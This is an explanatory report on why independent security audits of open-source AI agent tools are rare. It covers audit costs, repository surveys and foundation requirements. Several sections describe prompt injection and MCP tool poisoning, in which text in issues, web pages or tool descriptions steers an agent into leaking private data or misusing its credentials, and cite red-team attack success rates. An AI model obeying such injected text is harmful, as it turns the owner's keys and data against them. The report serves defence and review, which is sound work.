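# Independent security audits of open-source AI tools: why they are rare and what a review of an agent pipeline must examine

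## Agent pipelines, security audits and vulnerability records

An independent software security audit is a scoped review by people outside the project, ending in a report and usually a check of the fixes. Many open-source tools for building and running AI agents come into wide use before any outsider has examined their security, even though their public code should make them easy to audit. This matters because an agent reads text from strangers, holds its owner's credentials, and often acts without a person approving each step.

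A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that builds on such a model by keeping state between turns, carrying out plans, and changing its surroundings through tools. An agent pipeline is the language model together with the code, tools, credentials and data sources that let it act. Most of the pipeline is ordinary software and fails in the usual ways, but the model adds a kind of failure that ordinary software doesn't have.

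### One request, step by step

An invented but ordinary example is a small open-source agent that sorts the public issues of a code repository. (An issue is a bug report or a request, and on a public repository almost anyone can file one.) The agent reads issues and web pages, runs commands in a copy of the code to check whether a bug is real, writes files, and posts comments. It holds a repository token, a sort of password for programs, which lets it comment and add labels. It also holds a model API key for calling an outside company's language model at the key owner's expense, and a cloud key for the rented storage where it keeps test logs.

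The repository's maintainer types an instruction to sort the new issues. The agent's program combines this with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends all the text to the model.

The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool (such as the issue reader) and gives the values to pass to it. The model can't run the tool itself, so ordinary code parses the reply, may or may not check it, and runs the tool with the repository token. This handoff is a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Here the less trusted party is the model, whose output nobody can fully predict, and the more trusted one is the code that holds the token.

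The tool fetches the issue, and the program adds the issue's text to the model's existing input. This is also a trust boundary, and it causes most of the problems specific to agents because the input now contains a stranger's words alongside the maintainer's.

The model produces its next action from that combined text. It may fetch a web page linked in the issue, which brings in another outsider's text. It may also run a test. If the issue included a script to reproduce the bug, the test runs a stranger's code on the maintainer's machine, which crosses another trust boundary. The test output goes back to the model as more text, and the loop repeats until the model posts a public comment and stops.

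### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model reads text in outside material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. In the example, someone files an issue that begins with a plausible bug report and further down asks the agent to do something the maintainer never wanted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the agent version of this "agent hijacking". NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces it to how developers build agents, which generally requires combining trusted instructions and outside data in one input.

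Security people tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old flaw in which text from a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can close the SQL hole for good with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the data so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on their behalf.

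If that argument is right, and it has held up well so far, a reviewer should assume that some injection will succeed and ask what the attacker would gain. In the worst case David C describes, the attacker might as well have direct access to the tools.

Passing a standard test is weak evidence that an agent can resist attack. NIST staff and red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute attacked agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack the team developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate set of five harmful tasks, trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is two years old, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. The gap between ready-made and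 tailored attacks still matters, because a real attacker can tailor an attack and try it repeatedly.

### Tools from elsewhere: MCP

Many agents also use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data, which MCP servers provide. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 and later gave it to a Linux Foundation body, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which counted more than 10,000 published servers in December 2025. By July 2026, the protocol's main development kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026). Automated builds inflate such counts, but the protocol is clearly widely used.

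In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that runs the model is the host, and it creates a separate client for each server. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, and the host is responsible for enforcing these limits.

Suppose the issue-sorting agent gets its web-page reader from somebody else's MCP server. When the program asks for the list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. All of this typically goes into the model's input, which therefore contains an outsider's text before the agent has opened any issues. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, list attacks that use a tool's description, attacks that use the result it returns, and tools that change their behaviour after the user has approved them.

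Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but clients must treat these labels as hints because an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Model Context Protocol specification for tools requires servers to validate their inputs, but only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. An issue-sorting agent that runs unattended overnight lacks this second safeguard.

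Agents can now take more actions that may need to be refused. Acharya and Gupta cite a study by Stein of 177,436 MCP tools, in which the share that can change something outside the agent, rather than only read, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

Checking tools one at a time isn't enough either. The Model Context Protocol project uses programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. When one session has all three, someone who controls any of the untrusted content may be able to have the private data sent out. The issue-sorting agent has all three in normal use, even though its issue reader is harmless alone and its comment tool is more or less harmless too. Chu makes the same point about agents in general, that authorised actions can together cause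 harm even when no single action looks wrong.

### What there is to check

A reviewer first needs a threat model, which states what the project protects, from whom, and which inputs it does not trust. For the example, it could be very short. The project protects the three keys and the repository from anyone who can file an issue or edit a page that an issue links to. It does not trust issues, web pages, command output or text from MCP servers.

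In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from two open-source foundations, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) reduce threat modelling to four questions: what is the project building, how can it break, what should be done about that, and how well did the work go? They also want maintainers to write down which configurations they forbid or don't care about. Otherwise people will keep reporting "flaws" that an attacker could use only after taking over the whole machine.

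After establishing a threat model, a reviewer should check four properties of the pipeline. The first is credential scope, which is everything that the keys and tokens an agent can reach would allow their holder to do. This is usually more than the agent's job requires. The issue-sorting agent only comments on and labels issues, but if its repository token also permits code changes, those are within its credential scope. So is any access provided by a forgotten key in a file the agent can read.

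Egress is any route by which data can leave the pipeline. The most obvious route is the public comment. Data can also leave through the call to the model, anything a test script sends over the network, or a web request, where the address alone can carry data.

A write path is any way the agent can change files, settings, memory or outside records. Some of these changes outlast the session. For example, a line the agent saves to its notes becomes part of its input in later sessions, which is why Chu warns of attacks that an outsider plants weeks before they take effect.

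Input parsing turns incoming text or files into commands, paths, messages or data structures. If a program pastes an issue's title into a command line, a badly chosen title can become part of the command. This can happen even when the model works correctly, and reviewers were finding such flaws long before agents existed.

### Who reviews, who pays, what comes out

The word "audit" causes confusion because much of the security industry and open-source projects use it differently. The Cloud Security Alliance, for instance, describes an audit as a check that a system meets a certain standard, such as a password policy. In open source, it usually means that experts read the code. Amir Montazery, managing director of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges such audits, defined it at a conference in 2026 as expert review of code for vulnerabilities, logic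 bugs and other issues. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *When Policy meets Execution* (2022) adds that the scope should fit the project and that auditors and maintainers should work on the fixes together.

Several other activities pass for an audit in casual use. They differ in who is in charge.

| Kind of review | Who chooses the scope | Who pays | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
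| Independent audit | Maintainers, auditors and funder, by agreement | The project or, often, an outside funder | Usually a full report, after the fixes |
| Automated scan | Whoever runs the tool, within what the tool can detect | Whoever runs it; many tools are free | Usually nothing |
| Penetration test | The system's owner | The owner | Usually nothing, or a summary |
| Bug bounty | The owner sets limits; each hunter picks targets within them | The owner, for each valid finding | Sometimes single findings |
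| Unsolicited review | The reviewer | The reviewer, or the reviewer's employer or grant | Whatever the reviewer decides, ideally after a fix |

An automated scan is a program that compares code, or the list of components it depends on, with known problem patterns. It is cheap and worth running, but it doesn't take the project's purpose into account. In a penetration test, people attack a system under agreed constraints. The definitions in NIST's *Penetration Testing* include mimicking real-world attacks, often on live systems. The result shows what those testers could break in the time they had, but not that anyone read the rest of the code.

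A bug bounty is an open offer of money for valid reports. Doyensec's *Product Security Audits vs. Bug Bounty* (2024) says most bounty programmes give participants no source code or documentation, a handicap that disappears when the code is open. Small projects may still struggle to attract attention. Least Authority's *Security Audits, Managed Crowdsourced Security, and Bug Bounty Programs* notes that bounty hunters choose where to look and that newer or less popular systems may draw fewer of them. Least Authority sells audits, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the incentive problem is real because no bounty hunter is obliged to examine the dull parts of a system.

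An unsolicited review is a security review that outsiders do without being asked by the project. The reviewers may be academics, security companies or hobbyists. These reviews can be as thorough as any audit, but the project doesn't control the timing and isn't promised help with fixes.

Independent audits have limits. According to Montazery, funders typically decide which projects get one, and scarce money typically narrows the scope to the riskiest parts. An "audited" project may therefore have had only a fraction of its code reviewed, as it stood in one particular month. OSTIF also has its reports revised until every party is happy with the content. It helps to check the scope and version reviewed before reading the findings.

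Machine-run review is a search for flaws carried out mainly by an AI system, with or without human checking. It has no row in the table because it is a method. A maintainer can commission a machine-run review, a bounty hunter can submit the findings of one, and a stranger can run one without being asked.

### From private report to public record

When someone finds a flaw, news of it still has to reach the people who run the software. A security policy is a project's published instructions for reporting flaws, often in a file called SECURITY.md. Coordinated disclosure, formerly called "responsible disclosure", means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed date. OpenSSF prefers "coordinated" in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, partly because the reporter and the project have to work together.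 GitHub, the code-hosting site, considers it acceptable for the reporter to publish alone if the maintainers never answer or if they ask for too long a delay.

Suppose a researcher finds that the issue-sorting agent pastes issue titles into commands. The researcher files a private report through a form on GitHub, ticking a box if AI helped. The maintainer sees the report on GitHub with the status "Triage", and the two can write a patch in a temporary private copy of the repository. The maintainer drafts a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), a vulnerability record that a project can publish on GitHub, and can use the draft to request a CVE, an identifier in the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, the company is itself a CNA, an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers, and usually reviews a request within 72 hours.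 Once a fixed version is out, the maintainer publishes the GHSA. GitHub then publishes the CVE, reviews the advisory for its own database, and may alert projects that depend on the tool. Finally, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the CVE. The NVD adds severity scores and product data to some CVEs, and since April 2026 NIST (2026), which runs it, has given priority to those that meet its criteria. Most scanning tools rely on CVE identifiers, so they will probably miss a flaw that leaves this process without one.

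## Repository surveys: how many AI projects show signs of security review

A public code repository shows whether a project has a security policy, which automatic checks run on new code, and who approved each change. Researchers have counted these signs of security review across AI projects, and the counts are probably the best broad estimate of how much attention such projects give to security. The evidence is indirect, because a project can show all of these signs without ever having had an independent audit.

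### A health check of 25 projects

In late 2024 and early 2025, the security firm Ada Logics reviewed 25 widely used AI projects. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, paid for the review, and OSTIF supported it. Korczynski and Korczynski did the work and describe it in *A Security Health Check of 25 Popular Open Source AI/LLM Projects*. They chose projects for their popularity, their activity on GitHub and their relevance to building with language models.

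The projects had between 1,900 and 172,000 GitHub stars, which are user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity. The sample includes LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building applications on language models, and two projects that the reviewers class as agents, AutoGPT and AgentGPT. The largest group, however, is tooling for training models, and eight of the 25 projects carry Hugging Face's name. The sample therefore covers AI software in general, and that one company's practices strongly affect the results.

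The reviewers didn't contact the maintainers beforehand. They call the work an audit, but in the terms used here it was an unsolicited review.

Static analysis scans source code automatically without running it. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to find inputs that make it fail. A dependency is an outside component that a project relies on, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code.

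| What the reviewers checked | Result among the 25 projects |
|---|---|
| Activity | 21 active, 2 partly inactive, 2 inactive |
| Security policy | 9 had one, 16 had none |
| Security-focused static analysis | 19 ran none, 5 had some, 1 ran it on every change |
| Fuzzing | 2 had fuzz tests, but neither ran them continuously |
| Dependencies with known flaws | 20 had some, and 5 of those had 100 or more |
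| Automatic dependency updates | 11 used a tool for this |
| Review of pull requests | None consistently reviewed all of them |
| CVEs in the previous two years | 13 had some, 12 had none |

Some of these results look worse than they are. In a few projects, most of the flawed dependencies were in example code that users were unlikely to put into production. The reviewers' standard for pull requests was also strict, since it called for approval from two maintainers who had not worked on the change, which a project with one maintainer can't provide. Still, many projects merged changes that nobody had reviewed, which is harder to excuse.

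The missing security policies matter more for outside review. Korczynski and Korczynski argue that a project without a policy often hasn't thought about its security processes, and that outside teams tend to scrutinise such projects less. The second claim seems plausible, since a researcher who finds a flaw in such a project may have no obvious private way to report it.

However, the sample is small. Even if the 25 projects had been chosen at random, a result of 16 out of 25 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 45% to 80%.

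### What 100 hours of review found

The reviewers spent four hours reading each project's code by hand, or 100 hours in total, and found ten AI-specific flaws.

That is a lot for such a brief review. Four hours is far too little time to read a large framework, and the reviewers themselves call it the bare minimum. They used the time well, starting with a quick threat model before they opened the code. For each project, they worked out what it was for, how people would deploy it, how far its users were trusted and where untrusted input came in. Then they looked for critical flaws, focusing particularly on the 2024 list of the top ten AI risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues common software weaknesses.

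Several of the ten were prompt injections, including one where a stranger's message could pass for the developer's own instructions. Two came from projects that fetched outside data and gave it to a model, or trained on it, without checking that it was the data they expected. Ordinary software distribution has for years used methods such as checksums and digital signatures for this, but the reviewers found no project among the 25 that used them to verify outside data.

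The application was meant to let users upload documents from untrusted sources and ask a model about them. Anyone who controlled one of the documents could make the model give harmful health advice or leave out the other documents. No faulty line of code caused this flaw, and the reviewers found it by thinking about the application's purpose rather than its code.

One flaw per ten hours is an average. Korczynski and Korczynski don't link findings to projects, so the ten flaws could be spread over ten projects or concentrated in three. Reviewers might well find fewer flaws in the next 100 hours, because they tend to find the easy ones first, but they might also find more, because a four-hour review leaves most of the code unread.

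The reviewers also set up fuzzing for one project that had never had it, using OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. It found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. These were in addition to the ten AI-specific flaws, and finding them took mostly computer time.

### Why no CVEs can mean no reviewers

Of the 25 projects, 12 had no CVEs on record. A CVE appears only if someone looks for a flaw, finds it and reports it, and someone requests an identifier. A project that nobody has examined will therefore have no CVEs, even if its code has serious flaws.

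Suppose two tools have 20 flaws each. An outside firm audits the first and finds eight, which the project fixes and publishes as CVEs. Nobody examines the second. Someone comparing the two records may choose the second tool because it has no CVEs, although it still has all 20 flaws and the first now has 12.

The 12 projects with clean records may well be in the second tool's position. Korczynski and Korczynski searched them for signs of earlier security work, found none, and describe a correlation between a lack of security research and a lack of disclosed flaws. The correlation is partly built in, because a CVE is itself evidence that someone looked for flaws. Still, the absence of earlier security work removes the main reason to find those 12 records reassuring.

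Only one of the earlier CVEs at the other 13 projects belonged to a class on OWASP's AI list, and it was a traditional kind of flaw that could lead to prompt injection. Two people then spent 100 hours looking for AI-specific flaws and found ten. The most likely explanation is that hardly anyone had looked for such flaws before.

### Security policies and scanners in later surveys

Only 9 of the 25 projects (36%) had a security policy, but two papers report even lower figures for open source more broadly. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (2025) cites earlier research that found a SECURITY.md file in 7% of projects. *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries* (2026) gives 22.5% for libraries on PyPI, the main Python package index, counting only those with contact details on GitHub. The comparison is skewed in favor of the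 AI projects, because they were all fairly popular and the other samples include thousands of obscure packages. Still, it suggests that missing policies are a general problem in open source rather than one specific to AI.

Companies do somewhat better. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

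*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 GitHub repositories as they stood on 14 June 2026. Ordinary governance files, a category that includes security policies, were widespread. But the researchers picked the repositories for variety and included Linux and PostgreSQL, two of the most established open-source projects, so the sample can't show that a typical agent tool now has a security policy.

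The closest thing to a follow-up on automated scanning is *81% of Top AI Repos Have No Security CI*, a post by Anders that first appeared on a company's website. Anders checked the 500 most-starred AI agent and tool repositories and found no automated security scanning in 404 of them, a share close to the 19 out of 25 in the Ada Logics review. But Anders counted more kinds of tool, including ones that only check dependencies, and the sample includes an image generator and a collection of prompts, neither of which is really an agent. The method also relies on configuration files, so it can miss some scanners that a project switches on in GitHub's settings. Nothing in the post suggests that scanning has become common, but the 81% figure is too unreliable to measure a trend.

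### Maintenance and code review

*A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) counts 42,267 code changes and 4,731 resolved issues across eight leading agent frameworks, which have 16,000 to 119,000 stars each.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 16,950 MCP server entries from six online directories between July and September 2025. Removing placeholders, inactive copies and projects without working code left 8,060, less than half. The researchers report that 40.9% of those had been updated in the previous 90 days and that 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year. The second figure is hard to believe, because MCP itself was less than a year old at the time and the study's filter should have removed such servers anyway. The finding that many directory entries are invalid is better supported, since a manual check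 of 500 entries confirmed 93.5% accuracy in identifying invalid ones.

Even working servers tend to have small teams. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a median of four active contributors per repository from an earlier dataset of MCP projects.

Activity is a poor guide to security. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, studied 1,899 open-source servers and found strong signs of project health, yet 7.2% had general vulnerabilities and 5.5% had signs of tool poisoning, meaning harmful instructions in a tool's description. For *Stars Don't Save You*, TrendAI ran an automated review of 9,695 servers, with manual checks on a random sample, and found security issues beyond missing authentication in 2,259 (23%). The average number of issues per server barely changed with the number of stars or with a directory's "verified"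 badge. It also varied little with the number of code changes, except in a group of mirrors and copies with no changes of their own.

TrendAI sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in alarming results, but it has less obvious reason to bias the comparison between popular and obscure servers. Popular servers probably have more code in which to make mistakes. Equal averages therefore don't prove that their developers are as careless as those of obscure servers, but users still can't treat stars as a substitute for a security review.

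Maintainers often act when somebody reports a flaw. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) followed 53 publicly reported flaws in MCP servers. Maintainers gave 33 of them a high-priority fix and left only three reports unanswered, although the time from report to fix was 37.3 days. These figures cover only flaws that somebody had already found.

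Code review inside a project differs from an audit because it looks at one change at a time and the reviewer usually belongs to the project. It is still often the only time a second person reads the code, and AI agents now write much of that code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, which were not limited to AI projects. About 61% had no recorded review. Most of the rest had reviews only from other agents, and about 16% of the total had a recorded review by a human. The study notes that maintainers may have read some of the pull requests with no recorded human review without leaving a comment.

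Review practice seems to be improving. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of repositories with agent-written pull requests that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Some of the new reviewers may also be agents.

### What has changed since early 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the Ada Logics review on the same 25 projects, so any account of what has changed has to combine different samples. The clearest improvement is the fall in unreviewed merges. Programmes such as GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund may also have helped some projects. The later samples differ too much from the original 25 to show a trend in security policies or scanning.

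The number of tools that need a review has changed far more. MCP was brand new when the Ada Logics review began, and the review's sample contains no projects listed as MCP servers. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which its author updates monthly, gives a count of 64,935 servers in the official MCP Registry by 15 November 2026. Giving each the same four hours would take about 260,000 hours, or 130 years of full-time work for one person. Many are probably abandoned or trivial, but even a tenth would be too many to review by hand.

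### How to establish that a tool was never audited

A single report is enough to show that an audit took place, but showing that none did would take either a complete register of audits or a witness who would certainly have known.

No complete register of security audits exists. OSTIF lists the audits it arranges, and it published 24 in 2025, but it is one organisation among many. Commercial firms publish only what their customers allow. Trail of Bits, a large American security firm, has a public catalogue of the reports that "our clients clear for release". A tool's absence from either list is therefore very weak evidence that it has not been audited.

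Maintainers should know whether their project has had an independent audit, because auditors normally agree the scope with them. A careful researcher would first check the project's repository and website, the catalogues of audit firms and funders, and the credits in published advisories, which sometimes name the firm that found a flaw. The researcher would then ask the maintainers, specifying what counts as an audit and which versions the question covers. If none of this turns up an audit, the researcher can conclude only that no public audit existed on that date and that the maintainers knew of no private one.

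Even this search can miss unsolicited reviews. Ada Logics contacted projects when it found security issues, so if it found none in one of the 25, that project's maintainers may never have learned of the review.

The Trail of Bits catalogue gives a partial indication of how common AI audits are. In July 2026, two of its roughly 620 entries (about 0.3%) were labelled "AI/ML Reviews". The largest category by far was software for Ethereum, a blockchain platform.

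The count of two out of 620 supports the conclusion that published AI audits were a tiny part of one leading auditor's public work, but it isn't an audit rate. The catalogue covers only one firm's clients and goes back years before agent pipelines existed, which inflates the total. Each entry has one label, so a review of an AI product could be under "Technology Product Reviews" instead. The AI label also doesn't indicate whether the software was open source or had anything to do with agents. Blockchain projects have a strong motive to publish their audits because they need to persuade strangers to trust them with money, while a company that pays for a review of its internal AI system has little reason to publish it.

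### What repository surveys miss

Surveys like these record visible practices, which can overstate or understate a project's attention to security. A project may copy a security policy from a template and then ignore the reports it receives, while another may have no policy file but a maintainer who answers every email within a day.

Most surveys also favour popular or active projects, because without a filter, half the sample may be empty repositories, as the directory survey found. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) used the 296 most popular MCP servers for its dataset, and *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) dropped every repository without a code change in the previous nine months. These filters also exclude obscure tools, such as a hastily written connector with six stars that a company now runs with access to its customer database. Nobody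 knows how many tools like that are in use, and they are surely among the least likely to get an outside review.

None of these surveys can count private audits. A bank that builds on an open-source agent framework may well pay a firm to examine it first and keep the report to itself, so the true number of audits must be somewhat higher than the public record shows. If the bank doesn't send its fixes back to the project, other users still have the flawed code and can't tell that anyone has checked it.

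## Funding and foundation records: why outside audits are rare

A bank that builds on an open-source agent framework has good reason to pay for a security review, because it has customers' money to protect. The framework's developers usually gain much less from one. Foundations and funders publish records of which projects got audits, what the audits cost and what conditions applied. These records largely explain why so few agent tools have been audited.

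### A free tool has no natural buyer

An audit helps everyone who uses a tool, whether or not they helped pay for it, so each user can wait for someone else to pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A company that sells software can recover the cost of an audit through its prices, but the maintainers of a free tool cannot.

Trail of Bits' *Securing open-source infrastructure with OSTIF* (2024) quotes OSTIF as blaming "the lack of a profit motive" for leaving core open-source projects "woefully underfunded". Both organisations depend on audits for income, so they have an interest in that diagnosis, but people with less at stake agree. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports on a paper by six authors for a policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. They found that many projects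 lack reliable revenue and that the money is lopsided. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run on volunteer labour and sponsorships, took in about $2.4 million. (These are total incomes, of which security gets only a part.)

Most buyers are foundations, governments and very large companies. OSTIF reports receiving about $500,000 a year from the Linux Foundation and $777,000 from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency over 2023 and 2024. Amazon Web Services (AWS) paid for ten audits in 2022 and 2023. Such funders look for "critical" projects, and their choices include OpenSSL, curl and Ruby on Rails, which the internet had relied on for many years. Even if thousands of people have given a year-old agent tool their passwords, it has had little time to become critical in that sense.

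A lack of funding can't fully explain why outside audits are rare, because large companies back some of the best-known agent tools. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) took on four new projects from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, companies that could easily afford an audit. Some of them may have paid for one and kept the report private.

### What an audit costs

The clearest prices come from the CNCF, which hosts much of the open-source software that runs cloud data centres and pays OSTIF to arrange audits of it. According to OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2025), the programme spent more than $500,000 in 2025, with 13 audits completed or in progress. The auditors reported 112 findings with security impact. The projects fixed all 13 critical or high-severity findings, all 25 medium ones, and 95% of the 74 low or informational ones, for an overall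 rate of 97% by OSTIF's figures.

Dividing $500,000 by 13 gives about $38,000 per audit, which is a rough figure and probably a low one. The $500,000 is a minimum, and some of the 13 audits were still under way, so part of their cost may fall in another year. The sum also doesn't appear to include the hours that maintainers spent explaining their code to the auditors. The audits differed a lot in scope. The audit of Notary, a tool for signing software, covered two new cryptographic features, while the audit of KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines, covered the project's main branch.

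Other figures are higher. OSTIF reports $2.8 million for its general audit programme in 2025, when it worked on behalf of almost 50 projects, or about $56,000 per project. Slides from around 2024 with OSTIF's statistics give an average of about $74,000 per engagement. An audit of a small agent tool would probably cost between $40,000 and $75,000, although almost none of the work behind these averages involved agents.

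Audits in the CNCF programme cost about $4,500 per finding, which fits the claim by OSTIF (2025) that finding a vulnerability through one of its audits costs "a few thousand dollars". But two thirds of the findings were low severity or informational, and the cost per finding of medium severity or above was about $13,000.

The 97% fix rate comes from projects that had agreed to an audit and had auditors to help them. Many also had an incentive to fix what the auditors found, because the CNCF considers the fixes when it decides on a project's status. A project whose maintainer never wanted an audit could have a much lower fix rate.

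### Fast growth and few reviewers

Even with unlimited funding, agent tools would have to wait for audits because auditors have limited capacity. OSTIF is a team of four that hires outside firms to do the audits. It described 2026 as "booked and busy", though it said it still had room for new collaborators. At its 2025 rate of 24 audits a year, it would need about 21 years to audit the 500 most-starred agent and tool repositories that Anders scanned. Commercial firms add capacity, but they serve paying customers first.

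Even established projects can wait a long time for a review. A lead engineer on one CNCF project told CNCF in 2022 that the team had waited almost two years. The engineer blamed an opaque bureaucracy, not a shortage of auditors, and the review took only a couple of months once OSTIF was involved. A two-year wait is long for agentic AI, a field that *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) describes as "roughly two years" old.

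Manik Surtani, chief technology officer of the Agentic AI Foundation, says one kind of project that keeps applying to join is a developer tool that has gone viral, integrates with many frameworks, and has a single maintainer. Surtani calls this "the highest-risk position in open source". Such a tool could easily have most of its users before anyone has agreed on the scope of an audit.

Frequent releases cause a related problem, because an audit report describes one version of the code. Backstage, a CNCF project for building developer portals, had completed a round of security work with OSTIF by July 2022. An audit published in December 2024 found 11 issues with security impact, three of them high severity. New code may have introduced some of these, and the first reviewers may have missed others. Either way, someone relying on the first review in late 2024 would have been too confident.

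Audit reports on agent tools may well go out of date faster than Backstage's did, since eight leading agent frameworks had averaged more than 5,000 code changes each when researchers counted them. Funders therefore have a sensible reason to wait until a tool's design settles before spending $50,000 on an audit of one version, but people use the tools in the meantime.

Another likely cause is a shortage of reviewers who understand both software security and agents, though the evidence is thin and nobody appears to have counted them. The nearest evidence concerns maintainers. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, an account of a training programme in 2026, describes their shared need for knowledge and expert support. The team behind Nasiko, an agent platform, said the programme had made it "much clearer about AI-specific risks" such as prompt injection, but GitHub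 runs the programme and chose the quotations. Only two of the roughly 620 entries in the Trail of Bits catalogue are AI reviews, which could reflect a lack of either specialists or customers.

### What two foundations require

A project can also get an audit because its foundation requires one. The CNCF sorts its projects into three levels: sandbox, incubating and graduated. *$PROJECT Graduation Due Diligence*, its checklist for reaching the graduated level, requires a third-party security review. The project must also plan or track the repair of moderate and low findings and have a documented way to report security issues.

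The rule seems to work. OSTIF audited 15 CNCF projects in 2023, and nine of them graduated that year, according to Montazery (2023). By the end of 2025 OSTIF had audited 33 CNCF projects, 20 graduated and 13 incubating. OSTIF describes this as 48% of all CNCF projects, but 33 is 48% of about 69, so the percentage almost certainly leaves out the sandbox, which holds well over 100 more. The youngest projects are therefore mostly not audited, even at the foundation with the strict rule.

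The CNCF's funding matters as much as its audit requirement. It has invested more than $3 million in security overall, including the audits that OSTIF arranges. If it required audits without paying for them, volunteer projects might never graduate.

The Agentic AI Foundation and the CNCF, on which it is modeled, both belong to the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation began with two phases, Growth and Impact, and announced a third, Sandbox, on 1 September 2026. Surtani explains that projects previously needed wide-scale production use to enter, which new ones couldn't show. The CNCF could set a strict entry requirement because its first project, Kubernetes, drew on a decade of Google's experience with an earlier system.

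| Foundation and level | Adoption and community | Outside security review |
|---|---|---|
| CNCF, graduated | At least three independent adopters; maintainers from at least two organisations | Required |
| Agentic AI Foundation, Sandbox | A working implementation; a named, active maintainer; early outside interest or a credible case for the project | Not listed |
| Agentic AI Foundation, Growth | Two unrelated organisations running it in production; six months of code contributions from at least two organisations; an accepted growth plan | Not listed |
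| Agentic AI Foundation, Impact | Use on a wide scale | Not listed |

Surtani says the foundation judges projects at every phase on adoption, community and commitment to the foundation, but doesn't list security as a criterion. Sandbox projects get standard infrastructure and "no funding, no marketing, no scanning", which suggests that projects in the higher phases get some scanning. Sandbox projects have a year to apply for the Growth phase, after which the foundation's Technical Committee discusses archiving them.

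The Agentic AI Foundation asks applicants for "clear governance and security practices" in its guide, *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*. The guide lists GitHub and Cloudflare services for accepted projects, but no audit. Surtani's post summarises a longer policy, which may include security conditions that the post omits. Going by the published descriptions, though, an agent project could reach the top phase without an outside review of its code.

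The CNCF requires an audit only for graduation, so comparing the two sandboxes would be unfair to the newer foundation. The real difference is between the foundations' top stages. Surtani argues for the Sandbox phase on the grounds that governance is easy to set up early and hard to add later, and the same is surely true of trust boundaries. A short threat model would take a Sandbox project a day or two.

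A stricter rule would still apply directly to few tools. The foundation hosted ten projects in October 2026, including MCP itself, but the tens of thousands of MCP servers are other people's projects, and no foundation sets conditions for most of them. The law imposes few conditions either, since even the EU's Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

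### Paying to find flaws or to fix them

Even when someone offers a free audit, the project may have a more pressing need. In *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, a thread on the vLLM project's forum, OSTIF's founder, Derek_OSTIF, offered the project a free security review. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models, so agents often depend on it.

A participant replying for vLLM said the project was open to collaborating but most needed "people who want to help out addressing the issues". vLLM already had a security process and a team to sort incoming reports. Derek answered that OSTIF could help with the backlog of fixes and with any new issues the review found, and suggested continuing by e-mail. The thread doesn't show whether an audit followed.

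This is only one participant's reply, but it is useful evidence because the offer removed the price and people's time was still short.

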